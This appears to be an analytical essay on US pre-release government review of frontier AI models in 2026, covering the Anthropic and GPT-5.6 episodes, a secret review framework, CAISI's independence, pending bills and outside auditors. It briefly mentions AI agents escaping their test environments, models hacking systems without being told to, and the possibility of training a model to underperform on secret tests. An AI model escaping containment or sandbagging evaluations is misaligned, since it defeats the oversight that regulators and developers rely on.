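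A government that learns of a serious danger can't always wait seven weeks for its testing system to be ready. Lawfare published an argument that export controls could be justified for a model of this kind, because a hostile state could use it against fragile financial systems if its guardrails failed. The case for acting quickly is weaker if the guardrails failed only in the minor way Anthropic described. The government did not publish evidence of a worse failure.

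Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also made people suspicious of the government's motives, though the Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration denied a connection. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts.

Anthropic's customers regained access on 1 July, after 19 days. De Mooy observes that in that time universities, banks and health systems learned that the government could cut off access to an important supplier without warning, published criteria or a defined way to restore it.

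### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released them first to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work towards general release as fast as possible. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default but considered it the best way to get wider access.

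CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the lifting of the restrictions. OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would launch the models publicly two days later. The delay lasted about two weeks.

The institute therefore had a central part in this decision, even though Trump's order had given it none. Its testing was also no longer just a service to the developer, because OpenAI was waiting to sell a product while CAISI examined it, and a bad result might have made it wait longer.

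The request divided Trump's supporters in the technology industry. Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

### The unpublished framework of August

The administration finished its voluntary framework on time. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found in September that even the companies invited to the meeting were essentially relying on memory.

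According to people who attended or heard about the briefings, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the August meeting reports no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies that they would know such a model when they made one. That may be enough for OpenAI, whose newest model will always qualify, but it is little help to a smaller company whose model is excellent at hacking and ordinary at everything else.

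Officials asked for models that were nearly ready for release. Several agencies share the review, and during it the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, infers that the developer's own employees would also have limited access. If so, the framework would briefly restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most proposed rules do not cover. The issue was topical because an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in the escape of the company's agents that summer.

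The framework excludes open models, and under one clause it cannot be read as restricting them after release. A practical reason is that the government can no longer give defenders a head start once anyone can download a model. Chinese developers were also unlikely to volunteer. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. The administration had considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and a public warning about their use.

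But these reasons don't justify leaving out an American open model before its release, when a review would be most useful because nobody can withdraw the model later. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models. Nolan reports that excluding open models could help smaller developers by sparing them the review, or hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

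The secrecy may also reduce participation. *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement on the request in September, but the government still withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. For the framework itself, it cited three exemptions, one of which covers classified information. That exemption is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August when asked about the secrecy: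 "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to give the responsible staff enough power to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors would assess the models, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the company's controls.

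The June order deals almost entirely with people who use a model to attack computers, whereas the promises in the accord also cover models that do so without being told to. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such incidents.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", praised the companies for policing themselves, and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In December the companies set dates for hiring auditors and adopting minimum controls. This made their promises easier to check, but there was still no penalty for breaking them.

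### Does this amount to licensing?

The table applies the test of refusal to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the government wanted | What happens to a developer that says no |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's company agreements | Access to models for testing | It loses the institute's help; NIST has announced no penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
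| Request to Anthropic, June 2026 | A pause in releasing its latest models | Anthropic did not agree, and export controls followed |
| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | A limited first release | Unknown, because OpenAI agreed |
| Framework of August 2026 | Closed models that are nearly ready for release | Unpublished |
| Accord of September 2026 | Auditors and internal controls | No announced penalty |

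The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank is on the left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the system "de facto licensing". The paper's argument depends on four premises.

**In two recent cases, the government has decided when the public gets a new frontier model.** It had Anthropic's Fable 5 taken off the market and, according to Axios, gave OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6. Defenders of the order can fairly reply that it disclaims any such power and that OpenAI only agreed to a request, but this does not explain the binding directive the government used in Anthropic's case.

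**Developers have a reason to agree to voluntary requests.** An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release. The directive followed that attempt. The government's defenders can say that it responded to a new security report and would have done the same to a more obliging company. That may be true, and the order of events doesn't prove a wish to punish. Whatever the motive, a developer deciding whether to agree to the next request will notice that Anthropic declined and then lost access to its market for 19 days.

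**Other developers may comply partly because they fear the same treatment, but they also have other reasons.** OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after the directive. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's experience, which is very likely. Matthew Ferren expects companies to join the review voluntarily, if only to avoid stricter rules later. Just Security suggests that the largest developers may gain from it, because official status as a trusted partner would help them keep out competitors. An Axios source mentioned the wish to stay in the government's "good graces". None of these motives requires a threat, so OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's refusal.

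Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the practice is general enough to call a system and that the GPT-5.6 case settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. The case does show that the government was willing to delay another company's model, but both cases occurred in the same month, before the framework existed. The framework also excludes open models and probably many less advanced ones. The administration has since emphasised cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

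The argument is therefore convincing for the most advanced closed American models in June and early July 2026. Their developers needed the government's consent in practice, whatever the order promised. It is less certain that they still do, because the government has not published what happens when a developer declines a review or when the two sides still disagree after 30 days. The Brennan Center thinks a developer could then release its model but would have to expect legal or financial retaliation. A cautious company will probably ask for consent before releasing a model as long as the government can repeat the June directive without explaining it.

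Many critics of the system don't object to licensing as such. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer makes a similar argument and calls the existing system the worst version of a licence. An ordinary licence has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. De Mooy would add a rule that a model may go on sale when the review period ends unless the government cites a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

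Such a law would give the government more formal power than Order 14409 does, but developers might still prefer it. Under a licence with a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have known on 26 June the date by which it could either launch GPT-5.6 or go to court.

### Should the NSA or a civilian body do the review?

Whether the review is voluntary is a separate question from who should run it. Congress could give the NSA a formal licensing power, or the president could put a purely voluntary review under NIST.

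The main argument for the NSA is its expertise, much of it secret, in how foreign states break into networks and which flaws they would value most. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI companies tend to see catastrophic risks everywhere but lack the security experience to judge which ones need action. He says security officials also see risk everywhere, because they lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. He thinks each side needs the other, and that the review will work only if both treat it as real collaboration.

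Secrecy also has some practical value. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Foreign governments could also learn which attacks American officials fear most.

However, the government can publish the rules and still keep the questions secret. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption, which for decades specified the key lengths that brought a product under the rules, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied to its product without knowing how the NSA would try to break it. The government could similarly publish the kinds of cyber skill that make a model covered by the AI review.

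A simpler public rule would be based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. A developer can work out this number before training begins. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and later training can add dangerous skills with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore recommends using a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, and then testing their capabilities.

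Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian body could publish its decisions and defend them to Congress in open hearings. It could also look for more kinds of danger, such as the biological and chemical misuse that the order's cyber threshold would miss.

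The NSA has a conflict of interest as well. Because it also breaks into foreign networks, it may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret for its own use. A model that finds hundreds of flaws would increase this temptation. The order puts a separate clearinghouse under the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs, which should help, though the NSA has a part in that too.

Capacity is a problem for both sides. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that a political purge removed the NSA's leadership in 2025. It also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise for its leading role. Ferren suspects that the administration chose the Treasury because it was one of the few places with capacity left. The institute has tested unreleased models, but it is small and depends on other agencies for classified knowledge.

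The expertise argument justifies having the NSA run the secret cyber tests, but it doesn't show that the NSA's director should also decide which models are covered, since that decision affects companies and customers who have no way to question it. A new law could restore the split in President Biden's 2024 memorandum between classified tests at the NSA and unclassified ones at the institute, and let a civilian official make the final decision. That official would need clearance to see the NSA's full results, or they would have to take the agency's word for them.

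## Independence, money and legal standing

A civilian reviewer would improve on the NSA only if it could reach its own conclusions and publish them. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, Garance Burke calls the U.S. institute "an independent division of the Commerce Department". But no law makes it independent, and most of her article is about its closeness to the White House.

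A testing office's independence depends on who appoints and removes its head, who pays for it, who decides what it publishes, and whom its staff answer to. An institution can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, the president appoints American federal judges and Congress funds their salaries, but neither can simply dismiss them over a ruling.

### Who appoints and removes the director

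Since no statute creates the post of head of CAISI, the commerce secretary can fill it, redefine it or leave it empty. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the post in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days, as Transformer reported. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that he was removed because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration.

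The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a more likely explanation for Burns's removal than his conflict of interest. The conflict did give some reason to remove him, since he would have had to judge his former employer's models and Anthropic's competitors might not have trusted him with theirs. But the office could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and his time there was known when he got the job. If the quarrel was the cause, a future director has reason to worry about seeming friendly to a company that the White House dislikes.

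Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July without giving a reason. According to The Hill, his appointment was always meant to be temporary. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cites public reports that the White House ousted both men, but also writes that Fall resigned. There is good evidence that the White House forced Burns out, but only weak evidence that it did the same to Fall.

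Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the institute's acting director since July. When Fall left, press reports suggested that a permanent nominee was several weeks away, but there was still none on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so the institute has no full-time leader to argue for it when other agencies divide up the work on AI.

### Who pays

Congress funds the institute through NIST's budget. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated "up to $10 million", Roll Call reported, the same ceiling as in fiscal 2024, though the institute now has more duties and more company agreements than it had then. The words "up to" set no minimum, so NIST could spend less.

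According to Burke, the allocation is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. This fits the £66 million a year that institute had in mid-2026, before the Treasury promised it another £120 million.

The institute's source of funding gives it some protection. NIST has not announced any testing fees for developers, so an unhappy company can't reduce the institute's income by leaving, though it can withhold its next model. Congress decides the institute's budget, although a president can ask for a smaller one.

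Few people defend the U.S. institute's current funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agrees in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte says it needs close to $100 million a year, more than the British institute's regular budget. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the U.S. institute more money.

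### Who decides what is published

In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to press reports. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected at the end of that month, writing to Kratsios and the national cyber director (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Since he wrote to them rather than to the commerce secretary, he apparently thought the White House controlled the decision.

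Budd supported the NSA's work on cybersecurity and did not want CAISI to replace it. He argued that published evaluations help American developers of models and benchmarks, and that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His letter is evidence that the objection to secrecy did not come only from the president's opponents.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent his letter on 13 August and requested answers by 1 September. He asked Lutnick to justify the block on CAISI's reports and to explain why the department had taken down information about CAISI's agreements with technology companies. Transformer dates the removal to May. Khanna was particularly concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's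 AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

Since the June order, NIST has released assessments of three Chinese models, guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models, and the November draft on uplift. The claim in Burke's article that the institute has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

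NIST's list of the institute's publications shows no report on an American model since the joint tests of late 2024, so the gap began before the June instruction. The instruction may have blocked nearly finished reports, or it may have removed parts of the reports on Chinese models, as Khanna's complaint about propaganda suggests. Either way, officials outside the institute seem to have been able to stop it from publishing without giving a public reason.

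### Whom the staff answer to

CAISI's staff formally answer to its director and, through NIST, to the commerce secretary. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, under a recent and informal arrangement, CAISI officials had been asked to report to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

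Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but their account fits the removal of Burns. The informality is itself a problem because it may leave no document showing who asked for a report to be changed or delayed. If the president formally moved the institute, Congress could read the order and question the officials responsible.

Burke does not name the White House office. It may be the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes his aim that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House replied with a statement about the Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. The reply suggests a connection but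 doesn't show that the institute's staff report to the Force.

The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

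Stan points out that the Force has no budget or statutory authority, so it has even less legal basis than the institute, which has an appropriation. But the Force's leaders have powers of their own. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. This gives him legal power over some of the companies whose voluntary cooperation the Force is supposed to coordinate.

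### What a founding statute would change

If Congress established the institute by statute, a commerce secretary could no longer close it or rewrite its basic duties by announcement. The statute could also clearly exempt information that companies share with the institute from the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. That would make developers less nervous about handing over technical details.

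A statute wouldn't guarantee the institute's funding. Congress usually authorises a sum in one law and appropriates money in another, and it can appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing.

Three bills would create a centre inside NIST to do the institute's work. The House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, at a meeting on 25 June, a week after he introduced it. The table uses the substitute text prepared for that meeting (House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026)). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 8516 with Obernolte in April, and section 101 of that bill deals with the institute (U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026)). Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate counterpart, S. 3952 (U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026)).

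| Clause | H.R. 9363 | H.R. 8516, section 101 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Measure AI risks, especially to national and economic security | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Head | Commerce secretary appoints a director | NIST's director or a designee | No rule on appointment |
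| Money | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $10 million for fiscal 2027 only | No sum in the section on the centre |
| Defence links | Consults the Pentagon and intelligence agencies; may run classified evaluations | NIST coordinates with the Pentagon in setting up the centre | None in the section on the centre; a separate programme may use classified testbeds at national laboratories |
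| Publishing evaluations | Optional, at the director's discretion | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Company information | Public only with the company's consent | No use in regulating the company | Only the company and the centre may see confidential material |
| Expiry | After five years | After six years | None for the centre |

None of the three bills gives the director a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, so none would have saved Burns's job. All three rule out new enforcement powers.

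The bills treat safety differently. The word "safety" does not appear in H.R. 9363, which concentrates on threats such as jailbreaks, stolen models and tampering. Under H.R. 8516, the centre would support research on safety risks "across several timescales", including demonstrable ones. This is wider than the June 2025 mandate, which starts from demonstrable risks. The Senate bill has the longest list of functions, with 17. They include work on watermarking, which interested the institute's first director, and listing occupations that need AI training, which has little to do with testing.

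None of the bills gives the centre the duty it was given in 2025 to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. If one passed, a secretary might still assign that work, but Congress would not have endorsed it. Foreign governments would then have slightly less reason to suspect that American evaluations serve trade policy.

H.R. 9363 has the strongest links to the defence and intelligence agencies. The director would help define which AI systems the law covers, along with the director of national intelligence and others. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Trump's 2026 orders did not give the institute a comparable role.

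The Senate bill could make the TRAINS Taskforce's joint work harder. It would restrict confidential company material to the company and the centre, which could pass on only combined data that doesn't identify the company. This might prevent the NSA from seeing details it needs for a shared test, though a developer that fears leaks would welcome the rule.

H.R. 9363 has a similar difficulty with publication. The bill would let the director publish an evaluation, but not information a company had provided, unless the company consented. If testers find a flaw in an unreleased model, the company could argue that the result is based on information it provided. A court might disagree, but an office that depends on voluntary access would probably avoid a legal dispute with the company. The clause could therefore give developers something close to a veto over the publication of unfavourable results.

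### The money and the state of the bills

The House committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously but did not settle the centre's funding. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the authorisation from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because he couldn't yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit of 15 technical experts whom the secretary could appoint outside the normal rules on hiring and pay. The limit doesn't apply to the rest of the staff, but it would make it harder for the centre to compete with AI companies for more than a handful of people. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher authorisation as long as it did not endanger the bill.

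AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee's vote. The House sent H.R. 8516 to seven committees when Lieu introduced it on 27 April. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 26 February, and PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still lists it as introduced. The committee approved an earlier version of that bill by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk reported, but it did not become law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

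The bills have supporters in both parties, so they may be moving slowly because Congress has little time for a small office, not because it opposes the institute. Obernolte has also worked on larger AI bills that would write the institute into law along with much more controversial provisions, such as limits on state AI laws.

### Closeness to the White House

Some people told the Associated Press that the new reporting arrangement might bring the institute more prominence, and perhaps money, by putting it closer to Trump. Prominence matters because even an independent tester is not much use if its findings never reach the people in charge. The institute has lacked it. The White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, when it announced the project.

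Britain provides some support for this argument. Its institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and the Treasury promised it more money three months later. But it already had a much larger budget than the American institute when it still belonged to an ordinary department, so closeness to the prime minister can't explain most of the difference.

The main argument for keeping the institute at a distance from political officials is that they might alter or withhold findings that embarrass them or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Withholding and altering findings do different kinds of harm. Suppose the institute tests ten American models and finds a serious fault in three. If officials withhold those three reports, the other seven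 are still true, but readers can't tell whether a model with no report is dangerous or its report is just late. If officials can also rewrite reports, readers have no good reason to believe the seven.

The public evidence is about withheld findings, and there is no sign so far that anyone has altered one. The case for independence is therefore stronger for publishing findings than for advising the government. A president can reasonably expect to hear about a dangerous model first and in private, but that doesn't mean the president's staff should decide whether the public ever hears about it.

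H.R. 9363 would provide the access but has no matching rule on publication. Congress could require the director to publish each assessment or, where secrecy is necessary, a notice that the assessment exists and why it is withheld. The notice would not have to name the model. Congress would at least know how many assessments were withheld and could ask for them in a closed session.

### Outside auditors and who would choose them

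Other proposals rely on testers outside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh, objects that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the developers or by firms that the developers select. Those firms have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again.

Under one proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that chose to take part would pay fees to help fund the system, but the clearinghouse would assign the auditor for each audit. The AI companies that promised the White House in December to hire auditors by the end of the month can apparently choose their own.

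Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions that, in their view, limit the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of those decisions, *Slaughter*, arose from Trump's dismissal of an FTC member. If presidents can easily remove the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent, a statute offers the institute less protection than it once would have. But the clearinghouse has the same problem, because a president who can't dismiss private auditors might still replace the officials who accredit them.

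A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the institute certify "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation and some industry resistance to the audits and data sharing.

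Auditing firms would then need the institute's approval to do business, which would give it a kind of power it has never had. The commerce secretary would appoint the institute's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An administration that wanted lenient audits could therefore try to influence which firms received a licence. In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also provides for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

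The Super Intelligence Force may prefer a self-regulatory organisation instead. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set one up for safety and security standards. Such a body would be more independent of the White House than the institute is, but much less independent of the companies it judged. It would also overlap with NIST's work on voluntary standards.

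Outside auditors could do much of the testing, such as checking how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. They would have more trouble testing for the most serious national security risks, which can require classified information. The government could give some auditors security clearances, but it could also withdraw them, so private auditors would still depend on officials for the most secret tests.
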